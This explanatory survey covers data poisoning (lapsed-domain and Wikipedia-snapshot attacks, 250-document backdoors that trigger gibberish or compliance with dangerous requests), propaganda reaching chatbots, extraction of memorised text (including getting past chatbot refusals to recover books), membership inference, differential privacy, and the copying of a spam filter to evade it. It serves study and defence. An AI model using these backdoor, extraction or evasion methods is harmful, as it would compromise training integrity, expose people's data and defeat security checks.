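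Many text datasets are snapshots. Wikipedia regularly publishes a copy of all its articles, and Common Crawl does the same for a large part of the web. Everyone who downloads a given snapshot gets the same text. The weak point is the moment of copying, because a false sentence that is on a page at that moment can stay in the snapshot permanently, even if it is removed from the page minutes later.

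Earlier research on poisoning mostly assumed that an attacker could alter the training data and studied the damage he could do. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined how he could get his material into the data. They found two weaknesses, both due to misplaced trust. Developers who use a list of web addresses trust that each address still supplies what it did when the list was made, even though its owner may have changed. Those who use a Wikipedia snapshot trust that volunteers removed any bad edits before the page was copied.

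### Buying lapsed domains

The holder of a domain name, the part of a web address that identifies the site, must keep paying to renew it. If the holder stops, anyone can register the name and put new files at the old addresses. The published list still points there, so every later download includes the buyer's files. The buyer cannot change the captions, which are part of the list. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the developer and the maintainer see different content at the same address.

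The study covered ten lists of images. In LAION-400M, which has 408 million entries, 0.71% of the images were on expired domains. The share tends to be higher in older lists, and it was 6.48% in PubFig, a list of celebrity faces from 2010. By buying the domains with the most images per dollar, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M for $60 a year, or about 40,000 images at 0.15 cents each. New lists are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.1% of it, about 750,000 images.

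Buying a lapsed domain lets an attacker poison a dataset only if people download the images afterwards. To test this, the researchers bought six lapsed domains from each list and recorded the requests that arrived. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's images on the purchased domains, and if these images made up at least half of its requests. This rule excluded search engines and other general web crawlers, but still left more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

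The researchers did not poison any of them. Their servers answered every request for an image with a "not found" message, so the downloading programs skipped the image, as they would have if nobody had bought the domain. Each site's home page explained the study and offered to return the domain to its former owner, but none got in touch.

The researchers tested the effect on their own copy of LAION-400M. They found 1,000 images that were hosted on domains for sale and had captions containing a chosen word, such as "apple", and replaced them all with a single unrelated picture. They repeated this with nine other words and pictures. A model trained on the altered copy gave six of the ten pictures the planted label. In a parallel test, they paired ten harmless pictures with captions marked as unsafe, and an image generator's safety filter then rejected nine of the ten. Each picture required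 changes to only 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset. For $60, an attacker could buy domains hosting 40,000 images, but an attacker with a particular aim also needs the right captions and so cannot simply buy the cheapest domains.

Carlini and colleagues also checked whether anyone had already done this. In one older dataset, they found a single domain that had changed owners and now returned only advertisements in place of the original images. They found nothing that looked malicious in a sample of several thousand domains from LAION-400M. There is no evidence that an attacker escaped this search, though a careful one could have.

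### Edits timed to a snapshot

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes. Let *e* be the time of a bad edit, *s* the time at which the copying program reaches the article, and *r* the time at which a volunteer undoes the edit. The snapshot contains the edit if

$$e < s < r.$$

An edit at a random time will rarely meet this condition. But English Wikipedia makes snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month, and the snapshot program works through the articles in a fixed order at a nearly constant speed. The researchers could therefore estimate *s* for a given article to within about an hour. About 32% of the corrections they studied took longer than an hour.

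From these figures they calculated that 6.5% of well-timed edits would end up in the snapshot. They used 18 months of public editing records and made no edits. The timing estimate is cautious, but the calculation leaves out Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans, which would probably stop anyone who tried this on a large scale. The same calculation for 35 other languages gave a median of 8.2% and a maximum of 25.3%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes the moment of copying easier to predict, and datasets in those languages often depend more on Wikipedia.

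In both methods the attacker is a participant adversary, since Wikipedia lets everybody edit and anyone may buy a lapsed domain.

### Checksums and waiting periods

A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code. If the maintainer publishes a checksum for every image, a downloading program can recalculate it and discard any image whose checksum does not match. Carlini and colleagues contacted the datasets' maintainers, who then added checksums to six of the datasets. The researchers also added an optional check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they had recorded.

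The check stops split-view poisoning, but it discards many harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. Websites resize, crop and compress their pictures, so a strict check would throw away 62% of the images that remained. More tolerant checksums ignore small changes, but an attacker can design a harmful image that passes them. A checksum also shows only that an image is the one the maintainer saw, so an image that was harmful from the start would pass.

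Reviewers of the paper objected that the attack works only where checksums, a standard protection, are missing, and so reveals no new flaw. The researchers replied that nearly every large dataset of the previous decade lacked checksums, and that three more had appeared without them since they first published their findings. The reply is convincing as a point about practice. The reviewers are right that checksums are an old remedy, but developers will be tempted not to use them if doing so means losing most of their images.

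For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order over 24 hours. Volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to undo a bad edit, so the edit would be visible for only about a tenth of the copying period. They also suggested holding each snapshot back for a day and applying the volunteers' corrections before releasing it. Volunteers undo about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a day's delay would leave about one fifth as many in the snapshot as a five-minute delay. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness. Neither measure catches an edit that looks reasonable to a human reader, and Common Crawl has no volunteers to check its pages.

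### How many documents are enough

Researchers used to describe the amount of poison as a share of the training data. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), for example, recorded it as a percentage for each study it covered. If an attack requires a fixed share *q* of *T* training tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each poisoned document has *L* tokens, the attacker must plant

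$$N = \frac{qT}{L}$$

documents. Larger models train on more text, so *N* would grow with them and the biggest models would be the safest.

A test by Anthropic, the British government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute contradicted that assumption. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that they had trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained a passage of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens. The aim was to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after the trigger. In this case, the model would write gibberish after the phrase and otherwise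 work normally.

The attack failed with 100 documents and succeeded with 250 at every model size. The table compares those 250 documents with the number needed to make up 0.1% of the training text, the share used in an earlier study. It assumes an average of 1,680 tokens per document.

| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of the text | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
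| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it from poisoning. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution of the poisoned data. In another test, a model with 6.9 billion parameters learned to switch from English to German after a trigger, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the training data.

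The researchers chose gibberish because it is harmless and easy to measure. Their experiments with web-style training data therefore do not show that 250 documents could teach a model to write insecure code or ignore its safety rules. Anthropic notes in its summary that earlier work found such behaviours harder to plant, and that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for models with more than 13 billion parameters.

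The researchers planted a harmful behaviour during fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Two models learned to comply with dangerous requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again determined whether the attack worked, even when the researchers increased the clean data a hundredfold. But fine-tuning data often comes from contractors, so an attacker would need access to a supplier, not just a web page.

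The study also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the web data survives fine-tuning, which is probably the most important gap in the evidence for an attack on a real assistant. Training on more clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor, and earlier studies reached different conclusions about whether backdoors survive.

Anthropic also argues that the result helps attackers less than it seems, because their main difficulty was always getting any page into the training data. Lapsed domains and timed edits make that easier, but not trivial. If 6.5% of timed edits survive, an attacker who wants 250 of them in one snapshot must attempt about 3,850 in a day, and Wikipedia's volunteers would probably notice. Defenders also have the advantage of moving second, since they can inspect the data and the trained model after the attacker has committed to an attack.

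### Propaganda and pages fetched at answer time

Web pages can influence a chatbot's answer in two ways. They may have been part of the training data, in which case they helped to set the model's parameters long before anyone asked the question. Many chatbots also search the web when a question arrives, and software adds the pages it finds to the model's input. A false page that reaches only the search results is not poisoning, because the model itself stays the same. The operator can block the site at once, and the reader can often see it among the sources. (Fetched pages can also contain hidden instructions to the model, which is a separate danger.)

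Reports about the Pravda network often confuse these two routes. The network consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). A report in the AI Incident Database puts its output at 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people seem to read them, and The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of the sites. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, therefore suspected that the articles were meant for chatbots. Its researchers named the tactic "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

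In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published a test of ten chatbots with 15 false stories from the Pravda network (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*). It reported that the chatbots repeated the falsehoods about a third of the time. According to Gizmodo, 33.55% of answers repeated the false story, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither. Seven chatbots cited Pravda articles as sources.

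Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that the network was infiltrating "retrieved data", meaning pages fetched at answer time. Meduza (2025) quoted that passage under a headline about training data, and the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* also replaced retrieved data with training data. The chatbots' citations are good evidence that their searches found Pravda pages, but cannot show whether those pages had also shaped the models during training.

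A later test found much lower rates. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok each of 13 questions four times from Manchester and four times from Bern (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Harvard Kennedy School *Misinformation Review*, 2025). Only 21 of the 416 answers, or 5%, supported a false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers, or 8%, but just four of those used the link to support the falsehood.

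The questions explain part of the difference. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", as quoted in The Daily Declaration (2025), which assumes the false story is true. Alyukov and colleagues asked for a yes or no answer to "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which invites the chatbot to check. They also included three questions about well-known claims that the press had thoroughly debunked, but those three cannot account for much of the gap. Five of the 13 questions came from NewsGuard's report and produced 160 answers. Even if all 21 false answers had been among them, the rate would have been 13%, still well below NewsGuard's 33%.

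The rest could come from the choice of chatbots, changes companies made in the seven weeks between NewsGuard's report and the second test, or how each team classified answers. Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. Outsiders cannot check this because NewsGuard did not publish its full questions or its rules for classifying answers. Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives Surreptitiously* reports that NewsGuard also withheld the results for individual chatbots, so outsiders cannot compare the four that appear in both tests. The lower figure is better documented, but it is based on few questions and one day of testing. UTS (2025), an Australian university, informally retested two of NewsGuard's stories that November and found that ChatGPT and Copilot rejected both.

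### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda links to data voids, topics on which there is so little reliable material that a search returns whatever else exists. The technology researcher danah boyd credited the term to Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft's search engine Bing in her talk *Media Manipulation, Strategic Amplification, and Responsible Journalism*.

All 34 links to the network came in answers to narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. The three general questions, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, produced none. Alyukov and colleagues reason that if the network had successfully groomed the chatbots, links to it should appear in answers to all kinds of questions. Copilot supplied 28 of the links, Grok six, and ChatGPT and Gemini none. The concentration in narrow questions fits a search that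 found no better sources, and the differences between chatbots suggest that much depends on how each company's search works.

The network's intentions are harder to infer from the results. Alyukov and colleagues argue that a campaign aimed at data voids would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas Pravda republishes everything. But a network that publishes millions of articles on every subject will fill many voids without aiming at them. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes earlier research in which grooming works by targeting such voids, so grooming and data voids can both be part of the explanation. Reliable articles on neglected subjects would help whether the void arose by accident or someone exploited it, and search engines could warn a chatbot when a query has few good results.

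The propaganda could still reach training data through Wikipedia, a route that Carlini and colleagues studied. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had repeatedly used Pravda sites as sources. A footnoted sentence looks more respectable than vandalism and may survive for months, so its author would not need to time the edit to a snapshot.

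### A warning from 2017

In September 2017, boyd, the founder of the research institute Data & Society, told a conference of data specialists in New York that people would tamper with training data. Her talk, *Your data is being manipulated*, began with "Google bombing", in which many people link to a page to push it up the search results. In 2003, opponents of the American senator Rick Santorum had used it to attach an obscene meaning to his name. She expected the people who manipulated search engines and social media, and the governments that had learned from them, to target companies' training data next.

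So far this has only partly come true. The Pravda network may be publishing on a huge scale with chatbots in mind, but the available evidence concerns pages that chatbots find by searching, which is closer to Google bombing than to poisoning training data. boyd also said that most successful attacks on training data were still happening in research, and eight years later the successful examples from Carlini and Souly and their colleagues were experiments too.

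Her doubts about cleaning have held up better. She told engineers who trained models on Reddit and Twitter posts that a determined attacker could get past their filters, though they believed they could remove everything harmful. A filter that missed 250 documents among many millions would be excellent by most standards, yet 250 were enough to plant a backdoor in every model Souly and colleagues tried. One of her examples, in which researchers altered pictures of stop signs so that a vision system took them for yield signs, was an attack on a finished model rather than on its training data.

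## Language models that return their training data

Language models can also reproduce text from their training data, which puts at risk the people who wrote it or are described in it. In July 2023, researchers found that they could make ChatGPT abandon its usual chat behaviour and produce passages copied from the web. One answer contained a real person's e-mail signature with contact details. This text came from the model itself, whereas Rotterdam's welfare records had leaked through a file of charts.

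### Ten thousand passages for $200

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) report in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that they used $200 worth of queries to extract more than 10,000 different passages of training data, including paragraphs from novels, whole poems, program code and a bitcoin address. The longest passage had over 4,000 characters. The researchers also checked 15,000 outputs for personal information such as telephone numbers and addresses, and found memorised examples in 16.9% of them.

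Chatbots often invent plausible text, so the researchers had to show that these passages were copied from the training data. Because OpenAI keeps that data secret, they combined four public datasets into nine terabytes of web text and counted a passage as copied only if at least 50 tokens in a row matched. They had found that, apart from quotations, recent news articles never shared more than 25 tokens in a row with older web text, and they doubled that figure to be safe.

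This check missed many copies. The researchers searched the web by hand for 494 outputs and found 150 of them, but the nine terabytes contained only 70 of them. Both methods can confirm only text that has a public copy. A leaked private document would do more harm, but an outsider would struggle to tell it from text the model made up.

The researchers told OpenAI on 30 August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. They thank the company for working with them on a remedy, and 404 Media later reported that ChatGPT flagged such requests as a breach of its terms of service. Flagging these requests blocks one way of extracting the text, which remains in the model. In January 2024, after the New York Times sued over copied articles, OpenAI called such copying a "rare bug" and said the newspaper might have manipulated its prompts, according to Fortune (2024).

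ChatGPT looked safe in ordinary tests, where only 0.02% of the tokens it produced belonged to copied passages. The attack raised that rate 150-fold. The researchers then took the 1,000 longest passages they had recovered and gave ChatGPT all but the last 50 tokens of each. It completed only 3.5% of them correctly, while a related OpenAI model without the chat format completed 75%. Chat training had mostly hidden the memorised text without erasing it, so a company that tests only the finished chatbot can easily miss the problem.

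### What memorisation is

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token. The probability that it continues a prompt *p* with an exact passage *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x<sub>n</sub>* is the product of the separate probabilities:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid p) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid p, x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

If a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9, it will reproduce a 50-token passage only 0.5% of the time. At 0.99 per token, it will do so 61% of the time. Most sentences could continue in many ways, so a long exact match is very unlikely unless the model has memorised the passage, meaning that training has pushed nearly all these probabilities close to 1.

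The usual test for memorisation requires a copy of the training data. The tester takes 100 tokens from it, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it returns the other 50 exactly. Passages that pass are "discoverably" memorised. A passage is "extractably" memorised if an attacker who has never seen the training data can find a prompt that makes the model produce it.

Nasr and colleagues compared the usual test for memorisation with an extraction attack on GPT-Neo 6B, an open model with public training data. The test had identified 5,010 memorised passages in an earlier study's sample, and the attack recovered 1,799 of these, or 36%. The attack also recovered 618 passages that the test had missed, so a developer cannot treat the test as an upper limit on what an attacker might obtain.

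Larger models memorise more. In a billion tokens of output, the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA model produced about 630,000 different copied sequences, and the 65-billion-parameter version produced 2.9 million. Models also memorise more when text is repeated, either because it appears on many web pages or because the developer trains on the same data several times. Removing duplicates from the training data reduced the estimated total only slightly in one family of models, apparently because the method was too coarse to find all the copies.

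An average rate is a poor guide to how much of any particular text a model has memorised. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, in *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?*, tested 200 books and found that the amount memorised varied enormously with the book and the model, and that in extreme cases a model had memorised the entire book.

### Books from commercial chatbots

Those were open-weight models, which run without the safeguards of a commercial chat service. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such safeguards work in four commercial models in August and September 2025. The researchers gave each model the opening words of a book and repeatedly asked for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied at once, but the researchers first had to get past refusals from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1.

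They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words and divided the total by the length of the book. These were the results for the first Harry Potter novel:

| Model | Share of book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
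| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table is not a ranking. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, but the researchers recovered more text when they started again at each chapter and retried after refusals. A model that refuses to continue may therefore still contain the rest of the text.

The researchers mostly chose books that an open model was already known to have memorised. Even so, most attempts on books still in copyright recovered 10% or less of the text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned over 94% of four books, two of them in copyright. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after the companies had finished collecting training data, and the procedure failed on all four models.

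A reader who wants a free novel has no reason to pay $120 for an imperfect copy, and Ahmed and colleagues agree that piracy is easier. But the copy could be worth far more to an author suing the company.

The researchers reported their findings to Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI on 9 September 2025, and the first three acknowledged them. By late November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat product. When the 90-day waiting period ended on 9 December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

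Customers can also weaken the safeguards by fine-tuning a model. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full text. Models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced text by more than 30 unrelated authors. The study reports recovering over 80% of a book, with single passages of more than 460 words. Murakami's novels don't contain this text, so the models must have learned it before fine-tuning. A company that offers fine-tuning therefore has to test what text its models reproduce after customers have changed them.

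### Testing whether one record was in the data

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record tries to find out whether the developer trained the model on it. The model does not have to reproduce anything. If a clinic trained a model only on the records of patients with HIV, finding out that a person's record was in the training data would reveal that the person has HIV.

The attack uses the model's loss, a number that is low when the model predicts a record well. Models tend to have lower losses on records they trained on, but a common sentence has a low loss whether or not it was in the data. The attacker therefore needs to know what loss to expect for this particular record in each case. Shokri and colleagues introduced a way to estimate this in 2017, and Carlini, Chien and colleagues developed it into a likelihood-ratio test in *Membership Inference Attacks From First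 Principles* (2022):

1. The attacker collects surrogate data that resembles the real training data.
2. He trains many surrogate models on samples of it, adding the record in question to about half of the samples.
3. He measures the record's loss in every surrogate and fits one bell curve to the models that saw the record and another to those that did not.
4. He measures the record's loss ℓ in the real model and compares how likely it is under each curve:

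$$\Lambda = \frac{p(\ell \mid \text{record in the data})}{p(\ell \mid \text{record not in the data})}$$

5. If Λ exceeds a chosen threshold, he concludes that the record was in the data.

In a hypothetical example, surrogates trained on the record have an average loss of 2 on it and the others have an average of 3, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups. The likelihood ratio Λ is then about 7 if the real model's loss is 2, and about 55 if it is 1.5. The surrogates here serve only to interpret the real model's behaviour, whereas an attacker who wants to copy that behaviour uses surrogates for a different purpose.

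The threshold determines the attack's true-positive and false-positive rates. The true-positive rate is the share of members, the records that were in the training data, that the attack correctly identifies. The false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly identifies as members. Suppose an attacker tests a million people, of whom 1,000 were in the data, and finds 10% of the members at a false-positive rate of 1%. The attack correctly identifies 100 people as members but wrongly identifies 1% of the other 999,000, or 9,990 people, so fewer than 1% of the people it identifies as members were in the data.

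Suppose an attacker tries to pick out 1,000 people whose records were in the training data from about a million whose records were not. If he finds 10% of the members at a false-positive rate of 0.001%, he identifies 100 people correctly and about ten wrongly, so about nine in ten of his identifications are right. An attack with unimpressive average accuracy can therefore expose a few people with near certainty. For this reason, Carlini, Chien and colleagues argued that researchers should judge these attacks by how many members they find at very low false-positive rates.

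### The dispute over large language models

Membership inference works less well on large language models. They train on trillions of tokens and may see each text only once or a few times, so a single document hardly changes the model. Training many surrogate models of that size also costs too much for most attackers, so they use shortcuts, such as comparing the model's loss on a text with how well an ordinary compression program shrinks it.

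In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan and colleagues found that existing attacks barely beat guessing in most of their tests. They traced some earlier successes to the choice of test data. Researchers had often taken members (texts in the training data) from before a model's training cut-off and non-members from after it. An attack could score well on such a test by using names and events to date a text, even if it got no information from the model. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) is a benchmark designed to control for such confounders.

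In *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes and colleagues ran the compute-intensive version of the attack, training surrogates for models with up to a billion parameters. The attack did better than chance, but in realistic settings the probability that it ranked a random member above a random non-member stayed below 0.7, where 0.5 is chance. This is good evidence that the shortcuts were not the only cause of the weak results, though commercial models are much larger than those in the study.

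Fine-tuned models are more exposed because the fine-tuning dataset is small. In one set of results in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026), the best method found 30% of members at a false-positive rate of 10%, and 5.3% at a rate of 1%. The danger depends on how much the attacker already knows. At the 1% false-positive rate, he would correctly accuse 53 of the million people above and wrongly accuse 9,990. If he had 2,000 customer files and knew that a company had used half of them, he would get 53 right and ten wrong.

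Puerto and colleagues found in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that attacks also improve when they combine weak evidence from many documents. This helps a publisher with a large archive more than a person worried about one page.

Authors and publishers would like to use membership inference as evidence in court. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024), Zhang, Das and colleagues object that an expert could not know the false-positive rate without examining a version of the model trained without the disputed text, which outsiders do not have. This objection is strong against a claim based only on a low loss, but much weaker when a model returns thousands of words from a book, because chance cannot plausibly explain such a match.

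### Inference from the model or from the population

In attribute inference, an attacker knows part of a person's record and uses the model to work out the rest. Suppose he knows a patient's age, weight and prescriptions and wants to know whether she has diabetes. If 80% of similar people have it, he can guess "yes" and be right 80% of the time without using the model. Statisticians call this imputation, or filling in a missing value from patterns in other records.

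Jayaraman and Evans (2022) asked in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* whether published attacks achieved more than imputation, which is inferring missing values from population data. An experiment can distinguish the two by giving two attackers the same partial records and population data, but giving only one of them the model. If both correctly identify 80 out of 100 diabetics, the model has revealed nothing extra about the people in its training data. If the attacker with the model identifies 90, the extra ten are evidence of a leak.

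Earlier attacks failed this test, and attackers who could only query the model rarely learned anything they could not have learned by imputation. However, attackers who could inspect the model's internal values reliably identified some records that imputation missed. The objection therefore applies to many published attacks, but it does not make it safe to release a model trained on sensitive records.

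A correct guess can hurt the patient if an insurer acts on it, even when her record was never in the training data. Deleting her record would not help, because the model bases its guess on what it learned from other people's records.

### A mathematical limit on what one record reveals

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect a trained model. A training procedure *M* satisfies it if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record and any set *S* of possible results,

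$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for failure. Let *D* contain the record and *D*′ lack it, and let *S* be all the models that would lead an attacker to say "this record was in the data". The left side is then his true-positive rate and the probability on the right is his false-positive rate, so

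$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{FPR} + \delta.$$

This holds for every attack, including those nobody has invented yet. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a negligible δ, an ε of 1 limits the attacker to finding 2.718 × 0.1% = 0.27% of members. In the example with a million people, the attacker would find at most about three of the 1,000 members and wrongly identify 999 others as members.

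With an ε of 8, the formula gives 2,981 × 0.1% = 298%, which is no limit. Applying the definition with *D* and *D*′ swapped lowers the limit only to 99.97%. A model trained with an ε of 8 may still resist all known attacks, but the mathematics no longer guarantees it.

Developers usually achieve differential privacy by capping how much each training example can change the model at each step and then adding random noise. The noise also hides some of what the model should learn. In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model trained this way from the start, with an ε of 2. At that setting, an attacker who mistakes 0.1% of non-members for training examples can correctly identify at most 0.74% of the actual training examples. Google found no memorised text with the usual 50-token test, but reported that the model was about as useful as ordinary models from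 five years earlier.

That is a lot to give up for a general chatbot, though perhaps not for a narrow model trained on medical records. The guarantee also applies to each 1,024-token sequence separately. If a person's details appear in four sequences, the effective ε can rise from 2 to as much as 8. Text that is repeated many times therefore gets the weakest guarantee, even though it is the most likely to be memorised.

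### Whether a model contains personal data

European data protection law applies to information about an identifiable person but not to anonymous information. If a trained model counts as anonymous, its owner can distribute it without the duties that come with personal data. The Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of Europe's data protection authorities, whether trained models always count as anonymous.

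A model trained on personal data is not necessarily anonymous, according to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), because the data may remain "absorbed" in its parameters. It is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, the likelihood that somebody could extract their data directly or obtain it through queries, even by accident, is insignificant. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. They decide case by case, and may expect less testing of a model that only employees can access than of a public one.

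The EDPB expects developers to document how they chose and filtered their data, whether they used differential privacy, and how well the model resisted extraction and membership inference. It warns that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. The 2023 version of ChatGPT would probably not have counted as anonymous, since an attack costing $200 extracted information about dozens of people. A low average rate of memorisation would not have changed this, because the condition for anonymity applies to each person.

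Whether a model contains personal data also matters to companies that use a model somebody else developed. If it does, they should check whether the developer processed that data lawfully. If the developer broke the law but then made the model truly anonymous, the earlier breach should not affect the model's later use. The opinion guides authorities but does not settle the status of any particular model.

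In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that data with names replaced by codes may be personal for the organisation that can reverse the codes but not for a recipient who cannot realistically do so. The case did not involve AI, but by analogy a model might contain personal data for a developer with full access to its parameters and not for a customer who can only ask it questions.

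AI companies have long denied that their models contain copies of their training data. Google told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that "there is no copy of the training data" in the model, as quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Just Found Something That Could Shake the AI Industry*. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a German court held that memorised text inside a model can itself be an infringing copy, and OpenAI appealed. London's High Court held in November 2025 that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because it did not store the pictures it had learned from. In two 2025 judgments, American courts accepted that training can be fair use, within limits, and noted that the authors who sued had not shown the models reproducing substantial parts of their books.

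Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect American courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only where the work is straightforward to extract. Lemley has represented AI companies in such cases, but they consider this outcome unsatisfactory as policy. Under such a rule, a model could come to contain a copy when somebody finds an easier way to extract the text, even though the model's parameters have not changed.

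## Security filters whose scores could be learned from outside

A model's outputs can reveal how it makes decisions as well as what it trained on. An attacker who learns what a security filter treats as safe can try to make something dangerous look similar. In 2019, researchers demonstrated this on two commercial products, Proofpoint's e-mail filter and Cylance's antivirus program. Both products scored what they examined, and outsiders found ways to read the scores.

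### A copy of Proofpoint's spam filter

Proofpoint's filter wrote its scores into e-mail headers, the technical lines that mail programs normally hide. Customers used the scores to see how the filter had judged their mail, but outsiders could also obtain the scores. If a message was addressed to someone who did not exist, a mail server behind the filter might return it to the sender, outside the customer's trust boundary, with the scores still attached.

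Will Pearce and Nick Landers of Silent Break Security collected scored e-mails and trained a surrogate model on them. They presented the work on 7 September 2019 in the DerbyCon talk *42* (2019). The accompanying code became known as Proof Pudding. Pearce and Landers (2019) describe it in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* as a way to create a "copy-cat model". Unlike the surrogates in membership inference, their surrogate was meant to imitate the original model.

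The headers contained several scores. The researchers chose one that correlated with the filter's other ratings and used it as the label, according to PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, which is based on a case record by the research organisation MITRE. This score generally ran from 1 to 999, with higher scores meaning safer messages. The researchers' surrogate was a neural network that used as input the words in an e-mail but not their order.

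The filter was meant to detect unwanted messages. The researchers' copy of it suggested that its proxy for "safe" depended partly on vocabulary, which a sender can change without changing the purpose of the message. The researchers used what they had learned to write malicious e-mails that received better scores from the real filter. The case record describes this as a bypass but gives no success rate, so it is evidence that the method worked, but not of how often it did.

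Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) disputed the importance of the result. The copied score was an interim value that the product did not use directly to block spam, and the component that calculated it did not look for viruses. Most customers also used a newer engine that adjusted its scores in real time for each recipient. These points are good reason to doubt that a better score always got a message delivered, but Proofpoint also listed every version of its Email Protection product as affected.

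The advisory offered configuration changes but no patch. Proofpoint recommended that customers reject mail to non-existent addresses before it reached another server. It said they could also leave the scores out of the headers without making the filter less effective. Both measures make the scores harder to collect, but neither changes what the filter has learned about words.

### Recovering a model by solving equations

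Making a copy of a model from its answers is called model extraction. The simplest case is a logistic model, which turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability *p*. With two inputs, the model is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2.$$

The left side is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". Each query gives one equation, so three suitable queries are enough to find the model's three unknowns, the constant *b* and the weights *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub>.

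Suppose an invented spam filter uses only a message's length in pages, *x*<sub>1</sub>, and the age of the sender's account in years, *x*<sub>2</sub>. An outsider who knows this sends three messages and reads the probability of spam:

| Length | Account age | Probability of spam | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 pages | 0 years | 26.9% | −1.0 |
| 1 page | 0 years | 37.8% | −0.5 |
| 0 pages | 1 year | 4.7% | −3.0 |

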